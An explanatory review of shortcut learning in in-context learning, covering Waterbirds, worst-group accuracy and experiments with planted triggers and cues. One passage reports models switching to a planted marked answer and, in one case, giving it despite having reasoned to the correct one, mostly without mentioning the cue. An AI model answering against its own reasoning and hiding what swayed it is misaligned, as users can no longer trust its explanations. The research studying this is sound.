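# Spurious correlations in in-context learning: do models copy shortcuts from their examples, and how does the number of examples change worst-group accuracy?

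## Shortcuts in a prompt and how worst-group accuracy reveals them

In-context learning is the ability of a large language model to do a task from labelled examples in its prompt, with no change to the model's weights. The user gives the model some inputs with their answers, followed by one input without an answer, called the query, for the model to answer. Schoch and Ji (2025) call each labelled example a demonstration in *The Good, the Bad, and the Debatable*, a survey of how the choice of examples affects the result. The number of demonstrations is called the context size or the number of "shots", so a zero-shot prompt has none and a four-shot prompt has four.

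Here is a four-shot prompt for sorting reviews into positive and negative:

```
The soup was wonderful.                         positive
The film dragged on for hours.                  negative
Best noodles in town.                           positive
I walked out before the credits.                negative
The pasta arrived cold and tasted of nothing.   ________
```

Whoever wrote this prompt presumably wants "negative", but two rules fit the four demonstrations equally well. One rule is that praise is positive and complaint is negative. The other is that food is positive and films are negative, and a model that uses it will label the complaint about cold pasta "positive".

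The reviewer's opinion is the core feature here, the property that determines the label. The subject of the review is a spurious feature, which correlates with the label in the demonstrations but need not do so elsewhere. A shortcut is a prediction rule that uses the spurious feature instead of the core feature. Schoch and Ji list the shortcuts that earlier experiments induced through demonstrations: single letters and symbols, common and rare words, whole sentences, the length or style of a text, and concepts such as food.

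Shortcuts can also do harm outside film reviews. *Entangled by Design* (Vlontzos, Papanastasiou and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that uses a single hospital's records to predict patients' recovery. The measurement it receives combines the patient's state of health with an offset from that hospital's equipment. Within the hospital, the offset predicts recovery because demographics affect both which ward a patient is placed in and how they respond to treatment. The predictions fail at a second hospital with different equipment, and no test within the first hospital would have revealed this in advance.

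### The Waterbirds dataset

Much of the vocabulary for this problem, and some of the data, comes from image classification. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built a dataset called Waterbirds in which they controlled the spurious feature. They cut birds out of photographs from the Caltech-UCSD Birds collection and pasted each one onto a scene from the Places collection. They labeled seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls, pelicans and mallards, "waterbird" and every other species "landbird". The water scenes show ocean or natural lakes, and the land scenes show bamboo or broadleaf forest.

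In the Waterbirds training set, 95% of the waterbirds appear on water and 95% of the landbirds on land, while the remaining 5% of each appear on the opposite background. In the test set, each kind of bird is split evenly between the two backgrounds. A group is all the examples that share one label and one value of the spurious feature, so Waterbirds has four groups. The counts below come from *ExMap* (2024), a paper on finding such groups without group labels.

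| Group | Type | Training images | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | majority | 3,498 | 2,255 |
| Landbird on water | minority | 184 | 2,255 |
| Waterbird on land | minority | 56 | 642 |
| Waterbird on water | majority | 1,057 | 642 |

In the majority groups, unlike the minority groups, birds appear against their usual background. The smallest group, waterbirds on land, makes up 1.2% of the training set.

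How tempting is the background as a clue? Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, treat each input as a set of core features plus a list of attributes, and use Bayes' rule to split a classifier's prediction into a factor for each and a third for how common the label is. Written as odds, for a bird on water, this comes to:

odds of waterbird = (evidence from the bird) × (evidence from the background) × (waterbirds ÷ landbirds)

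In the training set, the middle factor is 0.95 ÷ 0.05, or 19, so a water background alone multiplies the odds of "waterbird" by 19. In the test set, the factor is 0.5 ÷ 0.5, or 1, so the background doesn't change the odds. Yang and colleagues call a correlation spurious when an attribute is associated with the label in the training set but not in the test set.

A classifier that used only the background would correctly label 4,555 of the 4,795 training images (95%), exactly half of the test images, and none of the images in either minority group.

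### Average accuracy and worst-group accuracy

Average accuracy is the share of all test examples that a model gets right. Worst-group accuracy is the model's lowest accuracy when each group is measured separately. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) write it in *ProME* as the lowest probability, across all groups, that the prediction matches the label.

Average accuracy and worst-group accuracy can differ widely. For example, a classifier might be right on 99% of landbirds on land, 96% of waterbirds on water, 80% of landbirds on water and 60% of waterbirds on land. Its average accuracy, weighted by the size of each group in the training set, would be 97.2%, but its worst-group accuracy would be 60%. If it got every waterbird on land wrong, the average would drop by only 0.7 points, because that group is so small.

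Average accuracy, unlike worst-group accuracy, also depends on how the groups are weighted. The same classifier scores 87.0% when groups are weighted by their share of the test set and 83.8% when they are weighted equally. Sagawa and colleagues weight groups by their share of the training set, so their averages are not comparable with an average over a balanced test set.

The imagined numbers are close to real ones. The usual way to train a classifier is empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which minimises the average error over the training examples. Sagawa and colleagues trained a standard image network this way in 2019, and it reached 97.3% accuracy on average and 60.0% on the worst group. GroupDRO (group distributionally robust optimisation) instead minimises the error of whichever group currently has the highest error. With strong regularisation, which stops the network from fitting its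 training set perfectly, GroupDRO reached 96.6% on average and 84.6% on the worst group.

The weakness of ERM persists. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) found that uncorrected classifiers were often perfect on the minority examples in their training data but consistently poor on unseen ones, because they had memorised the exceptions and still relied on the shortcut.

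### Why a minimum over small groups is noisy

Worst-group accuracy is hard to measure precisely when groups are small, which matters for prompts because researchers often want to compare many context sizes and pay for every query. As *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) notes, the variance of a group's measured score typically shrinks in proportion to one over the number of examples in the group. Taking the minimum adds to the problem because it tends to select a group whose score is low by chance.

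Suppose a model is right 80% of the time on each of four groups, so its true worst-group accuracy is 80%. With 50 queries per group, each measured score has a standard error of 5.7 points, and the lowest of the four averages about 74%. If the same 200 queries are spread over eight groups, the expected lowest score falls below 70%, though the model has not changed. With four groups of 642 queries each, the size of the smaller Waterbirds test groups, the expected lowest score would be about 78%. *Stylized Meta-Album* (2025) makes the general point that a benchmark's expected worst-group accuracy falls as the number of groups rises, and that a group that really is hard also becomes more likely to turn up.

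Estimates of the gaps between groups are biased in the opposite direction. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022) showed in *De-biasing "bias" measurement* that common summaries of these gaps, such as the best score minus the worst, overstate the true differences, especially when some groups are small. Resampling the test data to get error bars does not fix this, because the resampled gaps are also too large.

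Marchenko and Somov (2026), in *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific*, measured how much this matters for language models. They tested 36 prompts for spotting toxic comments on Gemma 3 12B, an open-weight model, and grouped the comments by the identity they mention. They calculated each group's accuracy as the average over the two classes. The best prompt raised worst-group accuracy by 1.9 points. If all 36 prompts had been equally good, the best would still have shown a 2.7-point gain by chance. When they resampled the test set, the group with the lowest accuracy stayed the lowest less than half the time.

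Worst-group accuracy can also understate a real improvement. In their multilingual test, one prompt raised accuracy on Amharic, initially the worst language, by 6.1 points, but German slipped slightly and became the new minimum, so worst-group accuracy rose by only 2.4 points. A curve of worst-group accuracy against context size can therefore bend because the model's behavior changed, because of chance, or because a different group now has the lowest accuracy. Reporting accuracy for every group, or for one group fixed in advance, makes it possible to distinguish these causes.

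Worst-group accuracy can also depend on which examples are in the group, so a good score on a small group may not hold for other examples. When *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) changed the mix of species inside the Waterbirds minority groups, the worst-group accuracy of one training method that had done well on the original dataset fell by about 34.7%.

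### The basic test

Researchers test whether a model copies a shortcut from its prompt by giving it demonstrations in which a spurious feature correlates with the label, then queries in which the feature and label don't match. Harutyunyan, Darbinyan and colleagues (2024), in *In-context Learning in Presence of Spurious Correlations*, did this with a small transformer they trained on numerical descriptions of the Waterbirds images. Each context contained up to 512 examples from the training set, with 10% of each class drawn from its minority group. They evaluated the model on 8,192 such sequences, drawing each query from the test set with all four groups equally likely. For comparison, they trained ordinary classifiers with ERM and GroupDRO on the same demonstrations.

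With queries balanced over the groups, the tester can compare accuracy on the majority and minority groups. This comparison is necessary because a model that always follows the shortcut scores 100% on majority queries and 0% on minority queries, and its 50% average is the same as that of a model that guesses.

Some testers draw queries only from minority groups, which requires fewer queries because each one bears on the question. But a score of 60% on waterbirds on land, taken alone, might mean that the model follows the background or that it is bad at identifying birds. Testers can tell which by also measuring the majority score, since 98% would indicate a shortcut and 62% a weak model.

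What the demonstrations contain matters as much as which queries follow them.

A fully confounded context, such as the review prompt above, has no counterexamples, meaning no demonstrations from a minority group. The core feature and the spurious feature predict its labels equally well, so the demonstrations alone can't show which feature the user meant. That information has to come from an instruction or from what the model learned in training. Calling the shortcut a mistake is a little harsh in this case, though it still causes errors if the queries come from a different distribution.

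A mostly correlated context contains a few counterexamples. If one of twenty demonstrations is a waterbird on land and the rest follow the correlation, a rule based on the bird fits all twenty and a rule based on the background fits nineteen. The prompt now contains the information needed to reject the shortcut, and the test is whether the model uses it. A short prompt drawn from skewed data may still contain no counterexamples by chance, which leaves it fully confounded.

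The two standard versions of Waterbirds differ in the same way. *AIM* (2025) describes the usual version, in which bird and background agree in 95% of training images, and a version in which they always agree. It calls the 100% version the most extreme challenge.

A group-balanced context, which has the same number of demonstrations from each group, is a useful control. The background carries no information about the label, so a model that still does worse on minority queries did not learn the shortcut from these demonstrations.

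### Shortcuts from the prompt and shortcuts from training

A model will have seen many ducks on ponds in training, so it may use water as a cue for ducks whatever the demonstrations contain. An association like this, which the model has before it reads any demonstration, is called a training prior.

Models trained on the same skewed dataset can have very different worst-group accuracy, depending on their earlier training. Ghosal, Ming and Li (2022), in *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Spurious Correlations?*, compared two image models, ViT-B/16 and DeiT-B/16, which had the same architecture and differed only in their earlier training. ViT-B/16 had seen roughly ten times as many images, and the two had received different image augmentations. After further training on the same Waterbirds images, ViT-B/16 reached 89.3% accuracy on the worst group and DeiT-B/16 reached 44.6%. These are old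 models, and their weights changed during the experiment, so the results don't directly show how shortcuts in a prompt affect a model.

More recent vision-language models, which take both images and text, rely on their own shortcuts. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tested a range of them on images made to contain a misleading cue and on comparable images without it. Accuracy was between 30.57 and 50.16 points lower with the cue.

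In an extreme case, Harutyunyan and colleagues trained their transformer in the conventional way on the single task of telling waterbirds from landbirds. It stored the answer in its weights and ignored the demonstrations, a behavior known as in-weights learning. Its worst-group accuracy was essentially the same with 512 demonstrations as with 2, and considerably lower than its accuracy on majority groups. A tester who looked only at the 512-shot result would have seen skewed demonstrations and an error pattern typical of a shortcut, and would have wrongly blamed the demonstrations.

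To measure how much of the gap between groups comes from the demonstrations, score the same queries group by group with no demonstrations in the prompt. Suppose two models both score 97% on majority queries and 73% on minority queries after sixteen skewed demonstrations, a gap of 24 points. With no demonstrations, the first model scored 94% and 74%, so the demonstrations added only 4 points to a gap of 20. The second scored 88% and 86%, so they added 22 points to a gap of 2. Although the two models have the same scores after sixteen demonstrations, only the second learned much of a shortcut from its prompt.

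The zero-shot baseline score can be low for reasons unrelated to shortcuts, because demonstrations also show a model the answer format and what the labels mean. If the labels are invented words, the score will be near chance and won't measure the model's prior. A group-balanced context of the same length partly solves this problem, since it shows the format and the labels without the correlation. A careful study would run both baselines.

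### Four views

Researchers disagree about how well capable models do on this test and how the results change as the prompt grows from a few demonstrations to hundreds.

- Models copy the shortcut: a model picks up whatever predicts the labels in its demonstrations, accidents included, and minority groups pay for it.
- Prior knowledge decides: what the model learned in training determines which feature it uses, and the demonstrations do little more than indicate the task.
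- More examples entrench the shortcut: a longer prompt with the same skew is stronger evidence for the spurious link, so the model commits to it more firmly, as Vlontzos and colleagues argue for models that work on tables of data.
- More examples cure it: a longer prompt contains more counterexamples, and with enough of them the model drops the shortcut and worst-group accuracy recovers.

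## The view that models copy the shortcuts in their examples

Demonstrations contain only inputs and labels, so a model that learns from them has to infer the rule. If a stray word predicts the labels as well as the meaning of the text does, there is no obvious reason for the model to rely on the meaning instead, so we might expect it to copy the shortcut. This argument also implies that a model that gets better at learning from demonstrations should get better at learning their spurious correlations.

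The cleanest evidence comes from experiments in which researchers plant the accident themselves, because they then know exactly which shortcut to look for.

### A trigger planted in the demonstrations

Tang, Kong and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners*, picked one label and added a trigger to the end of every demonstration that had it. They left the other demonstrations alone. The trigger was either a common word or a neutral sentence, "This is a shortcut." With "positive" as the chosen label, a prompt of this kind looks like this:

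```
A warm and funny film. This is a shortcut.          positive
The plot makes no sense.                            negative
I would happily see it again. This is a shortcut.   positive
Two hours I will never get back.                    negative
The jokes all fall flat. This is a shortcut.        ________
```

Someone relying on the reviews will answer "negative", while someone relying on the trigger will answer "positive". The four demonstrations form a fully confounded context. Tang and colleagues then tested the model on examples whose true label differed from the chosen one, adding the trigger to each, so every triggered query came from a minority group. They called these examples the anti-shortcut test set and reported how far accuracy on it fell below that of ordinary prompts on ordinary test data.

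They tested six models that are now old and small: two sizes of GPT-2 (2019) and four sizes of OPT (2022), the largest with 13 billion parameters. Three of the four datasets were reviews labelled by sentiment (SST2 and MR for films, CR for products). The fourth, OLID, was social media posts labelled as offensive or not. The main experiment used four shots. Because prompts vary a lot in quality, they ranked the prompts on a validation set and averaged the results of the best ten.

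On MR, the trigger word cut GPT2-large's accuracy from 63.5% to 22.0%. Random guessing between two labels would score about 50%, so the model was not simply guessing at random. OPT-13B was far more accurate to begin with, but its accuracy on SST2 still fell from 96.0% to 75.4% with the word and to 62.3% with the sentence.

Two controls make it unlikely that the trigger lowered accuracy just by corrupting the text. When Tang and colleagues kept the trigger in the prompts but tested on clean examples, accuracy barely changed. They report a difference of less than 5% on all datasets, although their table shows GPT2-large changing by 6.44 points on SST2 with the sentence trigger. That change was a gain, so it can't help explain a loss. When they instead used clean prompts and put the trigger in the test examples, accuracy changed by less than 4%. The large drops appeared only when the trigger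 was in both places, as expected if the model had learned from the prompt to associate the trigger with a label.

They did not run a group-balanced control, which here would mean putting the trigger on half of the demonstrations of each label.

### Where the trigger sits and how often it appears

On SST2, letters, symbols, common words and rare words all worked about equally well as triggers, and repeating the trigger within a text made the drop in accuracy larger. Rewording the prompt template or choosing demonstrations that did well on clean data made little difference. The trigger's position mattered more, with accuracy falling most when the trigger was at the end of the text and least when its position varied at random.

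An obvious objection is that real film reviews don't end with "This is a shortcut." A person who saw that sentence on every positive example might well suspect that it was there for a reason. Tang and colleagues partly addressed this objection by using writing style as the trigger. When they rewrote texts in the style of the Bible or Shakespeare, accuracy again fell noticeably. Style is a more believable accidental shortcut, because texts from one source often share both a style and a label. But the researchers still made the style match the label perfectly, which seldom happens in real prompts.

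In prompts with eight demonstrations, a trigger on one demonstration surprisingly caused a larger drop than a trigger on four. Tang and colleagues took this as a sign of a remarkable ability to spot shortcuts. Their experiment doesn't rule out another explanation, which is that the model may repeat the label of the demonstration that most resembles the query. If only one demonstration ends with the same sentence as the query, it stands out. The model would still be copying, but from one example rather than from a correlation, and a longer prompt would affect the two kinds of copying differently.

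They also varied the number of demonstrations, testing two, four, six and eight with the sentence trigger on SST2. The drop generally shrank as the prompt grew. It was largest at two demonstrations for the three smaller OPT models and at four for OPT-13B. If every extra skewed demonstration counted as further evidence for the shortcut, one would expect the drop to grow instead. The longer prompts contained no counterexamples, so the models did not recover by seeing the shortcut fail. Perhaps two demonstrations were enough to teach them the trigger, and the rest mostly helped them classify the reviews. Eight demonstrations is a short prompt by present standards, so this trend is weak evidence for what happens at two hundred.

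### Do larger models copy more?

Tang and colleagues concluded that larger models rely on shortcuts more, but their results don't consistently support this.

The trigger word lowered accuracy over the three review datasets by an average of 1.0 points for GPT2-base and 33.7 for GPT2-large. But GPT2-base's clean accuracy on these datasets was near chance, between 50% and 52.4%, so its small drops are poor evidence that it was less affected by the shortcut. The sentence trigger lowered its accuracy on CR to 9.9%, so apparently a model can learn a shortcut from its prompt without being able to do the task.

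The OPT models are a fairer comparison, since all four could do the tasks. These are averages over the four datasets, in percentage points:

| Model | Clean accuracy | Drop with trigger word | Drop with trigger sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 84.1 | 8.8 | 29.6 |
| OPT-2.7B | 82.7 | 5.4 | 30.9 |
| OPT-6.7B | 86.8 | 9.4 | 29.5 |
| OPT-13B | 90.0 | 18.9 | 32.9 |

With the word as the trigger, the drop doubles between the two largest models but shows no clear trend before that. A tenfold increase in size adds about three points to the drop when the trigger is the sentence. OPT-13B has the largest drop of the four models in six of the eight combinations of dataset and trigger, but on CR with the sentence it lost 34.6 points while the smaller models lost between 49 and 59. It also started from a higher accuracy, so its accuracy could fall further.

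For OPT, the effect of model size was reversed in a second task, information extraction. Tang and colleagues asked the models to extract the director's name from questions about films, and put the sign "##" on both sides of that name in the demonstrations. In the test, they put it around an actor's name instead. They did something similar with departure dates in travel queries, and tried words as well as signs. Performance mostly dropped much less than in classification, perhaps because the marked words were never in a fixed place. OPT-13B's performance dropped less than OPT-1.3B's in all four comparisons. The paper nevertheless concludes that larger models copy more in information extraction too, but only the results for the two GPT-2 models give that claim much support.

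*Inverse Scaling* (2023), which collects the winning entries from a contest for tasks on which larger models do worse, provides better evidence for the claim. One entry, Hindsight Neglect, asks whether somebody was right to take a bet. The answer should depend on the bet's expected value, not its outcome. In the demonstrations, the good bets all paid off and the bad ones all lost, so the outcome predicts the label perfectly. In the test questions, outcome and expected value disagree. The task has no odd trigger sentence, every demonstration has the correct label, and people also make the mistake of judging decisions by their results. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), models generally started near chance on this task and fell below it once their training used about 10²² arithmetic operations.

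Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, ran the eleven prize tasks on Google's PaLM, whose largest version had 540 billion parameters and about five times the training compute of any model in the contest. As model size increased, accuracy on Hindsight Neglect and five other tasks fell and then rose again. Only four tasks still got worse with size. Repetitive Algebra, another task with correctly labelled but misleading demonstrations, improved steadily.

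Wei and colleagues offered an explanation they called speculative, in which each of these tasks contains an easier "distractor task", such as judging a bet by its outcome. On this account, small models can do neither task and guess, medium-sized models can do only the distractor and so answer wrongly with some consistency, and large models can ignore the distractor and do what the question asks. If that is right, OPT-13B is too small to be the largest model tested. Its training compute is roughly 2 × 10²² operations, scaled down from the figure Wei and colleagues list for the largest OPT. That is close to where models start going wrong on Hindsight Neglect and far below where PaLM recovered.

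Song, Li and colleagues (2024) still concluded in their survey, *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning*, that larger models are more prone to shortcuts. They reasoned that larger models can use more of their demonstrations to learn a new link between inputs and labels, so they also take in more of any shortcuts the demonstrations contain.

Some recent results fit this view. *When Context Misleads* (2026) measured whether models answer from reality or from misleading rules in the prompt. Larger Qwen3 base models were better at ordinary in-context learning but, overall, worse at resisting the misleading context. Removing the demonstrations restored more correct answers than removing any other part of the prompt. Even the recent Gemini 3.5 Flash scored only 13.56% on this benchmark.

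These tests differ somewhat. A model that fails on misleading rules has followed its prompt over the facts, whereas a model facing a planted trigger has to choose between two rules that both fit the demonstrations. In Hindsight Neglect, the question itself makes clear which rule is wanted, if the model can understand it. Larger models are probably better at finding the pattern in their demonstrations, and they may also be better at recognizing that the pattern is not what the user asked for. Which effect is stronger seems to depend on whether anything in the prompt besides the demonstrations points to the right rule. This evidence does not show that larger models copy more in general.

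### Concepts instead of trigger words

The earlier example of a prompt in which reviews that mention food are always positive is closer to ordinary data than a prompt with a planted sentence. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023) tested such prompts on GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, in *Explore Spurious Correlations at the Concept Level in Language Models*. A concept here is a subject, such as food, price or acting, that a text can mention in many ways. A model that has seen "salsa" and "burgers" in positive reviews may treat "Thai steak" as a sign that a review is positive.

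Each prompt had eight demonstrations. In a biased prompt, the four that mentioned the concept all had one label, and the remaining four all had the other. In a balanced prompt, each group of four had an even mix of labels. The balanced prompt is the control that the trigger experiment lacked. Zhou and colleagues ran each comparison three times with different demonstrations, on twelve pairings of a concept with a set of reviews of shoes, films, restaurants or local businesses. They did not add anything to the test texts.

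They measured the shortcut with a number called Bias@C. For a task with two labels it is built from four accuracies:

Bias@C = (positive texts with the concept − positive texts without it) − (negative texts with the concept − negative texts without it)

Suppose a model is right on 97% of positive reviews that mention food, 95% of other positive reviews, 90% of negative reviews that mention food and 94% of other negative reviews. Then Bias@C is (97 − 95) − (90 − 94), or 6 points. The positive value means that mentions of food push the model towards "positive". These are the accuracies of the four groups, so if the prompt links food with "positive", Bias@C is the total for the two majority groups minus the total for the two minority groups.

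The biased prompts changed this number only slightly. It rose from 9.5 to 11.0 for the colour of shoes and from 0.7 to 3.2 for food in restaurant reviews. For shoe size, where the demonstrations linked the concept with negative reviews, it fell from 1.0 to −2.6. In three of the twelve cases it moved opposite to the expected direction, including music in film reviews, where it fell from 6.4 to 5.5. The average shift in the expected direction was 1.2 points. These figures follow the labels in the results table. The paper's text and table differ on which of two "service" concepts had the negative demonstrations, and following the text would roughly halve the average. Accuracy fell from 76.80% to 76.42% on texts that mention the concept and from 76.37% to 75.58% on the others.

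GPT-3.5 did pick up a little of the correlation, but the effect is tiny compared with the collapse of GPT2-large. Several differences between the experiments could explain this. GPT-3.5 is a much stronger model, and the concept was spread over many words, while the trigger in the GPT2-large experiment was always the same string in the same place. For most of the datasets, ChatGPT decided which texts mentioned a concept. It agreed with human labels about 90% of the time where Zhou and colleagues could check, and mislabelled texts would blur the groups and shrink the measured effect. Zhou and colleagues suspected that a few demonstrations are not enough to form a strong link. Fine-tuning, which changes the weights using thousands of examples, did more harm in their tests. With biased training data, a small model's average accuracy on texts with the concept fell from 79.4% to 74.3%.

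With balanced prompts, whose demonstrations contain no correlation, Bias@C for the style of shoes was already 11.6, and the biased prompt added only one point. Song and colleagues call a shortcut "acquired" if it comes from the demonstrations and "instinctive" if it is a preference the model already had. They argue that experiments on acquired shortcuts should first remove or reduce the instinctive ones, which can also make it easier for a model to acquire a matching shortcut from its prompt. They also point out that most studies assume the shortcut is known in advance. People who write prompts for real work usually don't know which shortcuts to check for.

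### Planted cues in newer models

Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, ran an experiment similar to the trigger experiment on ten models from 2024 and early 2025. Their prompts began with easy multiple-choice examples in which a black square marked each correct answer. The last question came from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and its square marked an option that could be wrong. They looked only at questions where the marked option differed from the answer the model gave without the examples and squares, and counted how often the model switched to the marked option.

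All ten models did this. The rate ranged from 12.9% for DeepSeek R1 to 43.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and was 15.2% for GPT-4o. Adding a harmless phrase to the question made models change their answers only 1% to 4% of the time. A white square, added in case models had seen the black one in training, gave rates between 8.2% and 22.0%.

Reasoning at length before answering did not consistently make models less likely to follow the black square. DeepSeek R1 followed it less often than its non-reasoning counterpart (12.9% against 20.4%), but Google's reasoning model followed it more often than the ordinary version did (21.6% against 15.1%). When the square had changed their answer, reasoning models mentioned its influence between 17% and 35% of the time, while the others did so at most 4% of the time.

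The models' responses do not always look careless. In one, Google's model worked out the right answer, concluded from the examples that the user wanted the marked option, and gave that instead. A test that plants a perfectly predictive cue in every example and then treats the cue as misleading measures obedience as well as gullibility. Chua and Evans acknowledge that their cues are artificial and that more realistic settings are needed.

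Another limitation of tests made only of conflicts is that they measure how far a shortcut can mislead a model, but not how often it will or how much it helps when it is right. If trigger and label disagreed in only 5% of reviews, the 34 points that OPT-13B lost on SST2 would lower average accuracy by about 1.7 points, but worst-group accuracy would still fall by roughly 34.

In *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) trained two small models from 2024, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, with four published methods meant to make a model give the same answer with and without a cue such as "I believe the answer is B". All four made the models follow wrong cues less, which would have counted as a success in earlier evaluations of these methods because they used only wrong cues. Gupta and colleagues also tested right cues, on questions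 that the models got wrong unaided, and these had lost about as much influence. The models had learned to give cues less weight but not to judge when a cue was worth following.

The benefit also carried over poorly to other cues, including squares in the demonstrations like those of Chua and Evans. Averaged over five kinds of cue not used in training, one method left Llama as easy to mislead as before, and the best method produced a 23-point drop in how often it was misled.

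Demonstrations can also reduce a model's reliance on a shortcut. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) had models predict grades from data that included spurious features. Without demonstrations, the Claude models and DeepSeek R1 made worse predictions the longer they reasoned. With a few demonstrations, every model's predictions became more accurate, however long it reasoned. The prompts without demonstrations had no examples to copy, so the misleading expectation must have come from the models themselves.

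## The view that prior knowledge decides which feature wins

In a fully confounded context, two features predict the labels equally well, so the examples don't determine which one to use. On this view, the model chooses using preferences it acquired in training. If people who sort reviews usually care about the reviewer's opinion, a well-trained model will probably use the opinion, and a chance correlation between food and the labels won't do much harm.

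Bayes' rule gives a simple version of the argument. For a model choosing between a sentiment rule and a topic rule:

odds of the sentiment rule after the demonstrations = (odds before them) × (probability of the labels under the sentiment rule ÷ probability of the labels under the topic rule)

In a fully confounded context, both rules predict every label, so the fraction is 1 and the odds stay as they were after training, however many demonstrations the prompt contains. A counterexample changes the fraction because only one rule predicts its label. Language models need not reason this way, but the formula distinguishes the claim that prior knowledge decides between rules that fit the demonstrations equally well from the stronger claim that prior knowledge wins even when the demonstrations contradict it.

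### Demonstrations that fit two rules

Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, tested both claims on GPT-3 models, which are now several generations old. Each prompt had 16 demonstrations in random order, eight labelled 1 and eight labelled 0, and each of two features predicted all 16 labels. They used digits as labels so that the label names would not reveal the task.

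In one experiment the two features were sentiment and topic. The demonstrations came from two of the four possible groups and the test reviews from the other two:

| | Film review | Restaurant review |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | Demonstrations, labelled 1 | Test: 1 by sentiment, 0 by topic |
| Negative | Test: 0 by sentiment, 1 by topic | Demonstrations, labelled 0 |

They scored the model's answers on 1,200 test items twice, once against each feature:

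accuracy on a feature = (answers that match the feature) ÷ 1,200

The features disagree on every test item and there are only two possible answers, so the two accuracies always add up to 100%. A score near 50% means the model either has no overall preference or is guessing. Si and colleagues averaged the results over three sets of demonstrations and corrected for any general bias towards one of the digits.

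The instruction-tuned version of GPT-3, text-davinci-002, followed sentiment on 92.4% of these reviews and topic on 7.6%. Whether that is a good result depends on which of the two the user wanted. The two test groups are the same size, so accuracy on the worse one was between 84.8% and 92.4% if the user wanted sentiment. With the same model and prompt, it was at most 7.6% if the user wanted topic.

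### What GPT-3 preferred

Si and colleagues repeated the experiment on four kinds of task, each time setting the dataset's usual label against a rival feature. They compared text-davinci-002 with davinci, a base model without instruction tuning. These are some of the accuracies on the usual label, in percent:

| Usual label against rival feature | davinci | text-davinci-002 |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment against topic | 56.1 | 92.4 |
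| Sentiment against length | 98.4 | 98.6 |
| Sentiment against final punctuation mark | 98.3 | 99.1 |
| Toxicity against all its rivals | 45.8 | 45.9 |
| Entailment against genre | 11.5 | 65.9 |
| Entailment against word overlap | 30.5 | 60.8 |
| Answer to a yes/no question against all its rivals | 38.2 | 73.4 |

Both models strongly favored sentiment over surface features such as length and punctuation. Topic competed more strongly with sentiment, and the base model was split almost evenly between the two.

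Si and colleagues found no clear preference on average between toxicity and the features competing with it, which included the gender, race or religion mentioned in a comment. The results varied by feature, and the base model followed capital letters 67.6% of the time when they competed with toxicity. The near-even scores may also mean that the models weren't very good at recognizing toxicity as the dataset defines it, since text-davinci-002's accuracy rose only to 60.1% when the prompt explicitly told it to judge toxicity.

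The two models differed on tasks with a pair of texts, such as entailment, where the model predicts whether a second sentence follows from the first. The base model mostly followed the rival features, including whether all the words of the second sentence also appear in the first. The instruction-tuned model mostly followed meaning. Si and colleagues describe the base model as favouring shallow features, but its strongest preference was for genre, such as government documents versus fiction, which is not especially shallow.

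They suggest that instruction tuning may have exposed text-davinci-002 to similar tasks. If that is the reason, its good behavior might not extend to an unfamiliar task. The comparison can't isolate the effect of instruction tuning, because the two models also had different pretraining data.

### Trying to change the preference

Si and colleagues then tried to steer the models towards one feature in four ways, each applied separately:

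- Label words: replace the digits with words that fit the intended feature, such as "short" and "long" for length.
- Instruction: begin the prompt with a description of the task.
- Explanation: follow each demonstration with a stock reason, such as a sentence noting that the review ends with an exclamation mark.
- Disambiguating demonstrations: replace half of the 16 demonstrations with counterexamples to the unintended rule.

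The next table shows the average change in accuracy on the intended feature, in percentage points. The columns for the usual label leave out sentiment, which the models already preferred.

| | davinci, towards usual label | text-davinci-002, towards usual label | davinci, towards rival | text-davinci-002, towards rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before steering | 39.5% | 59.1% | 46.9% | 30.5% |
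| Label words | +11.9 | +7.1 | +15.6 | +24.4 |
| Instruction | +1.6 | +12.2 | −2.4 | +24.2 |
| Explanation | +14.4 | +6.9 | +14.3 | +33.8 |
| Disambiguating demonstrations | +12.9 | +9.4 | +18.6 | +21.1 |

Instructions had almost no effect on the base model, which had not been trained to follow them. For text-davinci-002, label words moved the model towards the rival feature slightly more than eight counterexamples did. Song and colleagues point out that a word like "positive" helps a model recognize sentiment classification in a way that a symbol like "1" does not. If a model can recognize a familiar task from one word, it may depend little on the examples to work out the rule.

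Si and colleagues concluded that steering works best when the model has a weak preference or already favours the intended feature, and that strong preferences are hard to overcome. Their results for individual features complicate this. The following are text-davinci-002's accuracies, in percent, when the intended feature was a rival of sentiment:

| Intended feature | Before steering | Disambiguating demonstrations | Label words | Instruction | Explanation |
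|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic | 7.6 | 99.3 | 99.5 | 98.9 | 73.6 |
| Capital letters | 1.6 | 43.8 | 12.8 | 38.3 | 44.0 |
| Length | 1.4 | 23.9 | 72.3 | 18.9 | 57.4 |
| Final punctuation mark | 0.9 | 2.0 | 3.4 | about 15 | 49.5 |

Three of the four methods almost completely reversed a strong preference (92.4%) for sentiment over topic. The preference for sentiment over punctuation started only slightly higher but hardly changed, except with explanations, which brought accuracy to about the level of guessing. The strength of the initial preference therefore can't fully explain how much a preference changes. Si and colleagues suspect that models find some features, such as word overlap, harder to recognize, and the same may be true of punctuation.

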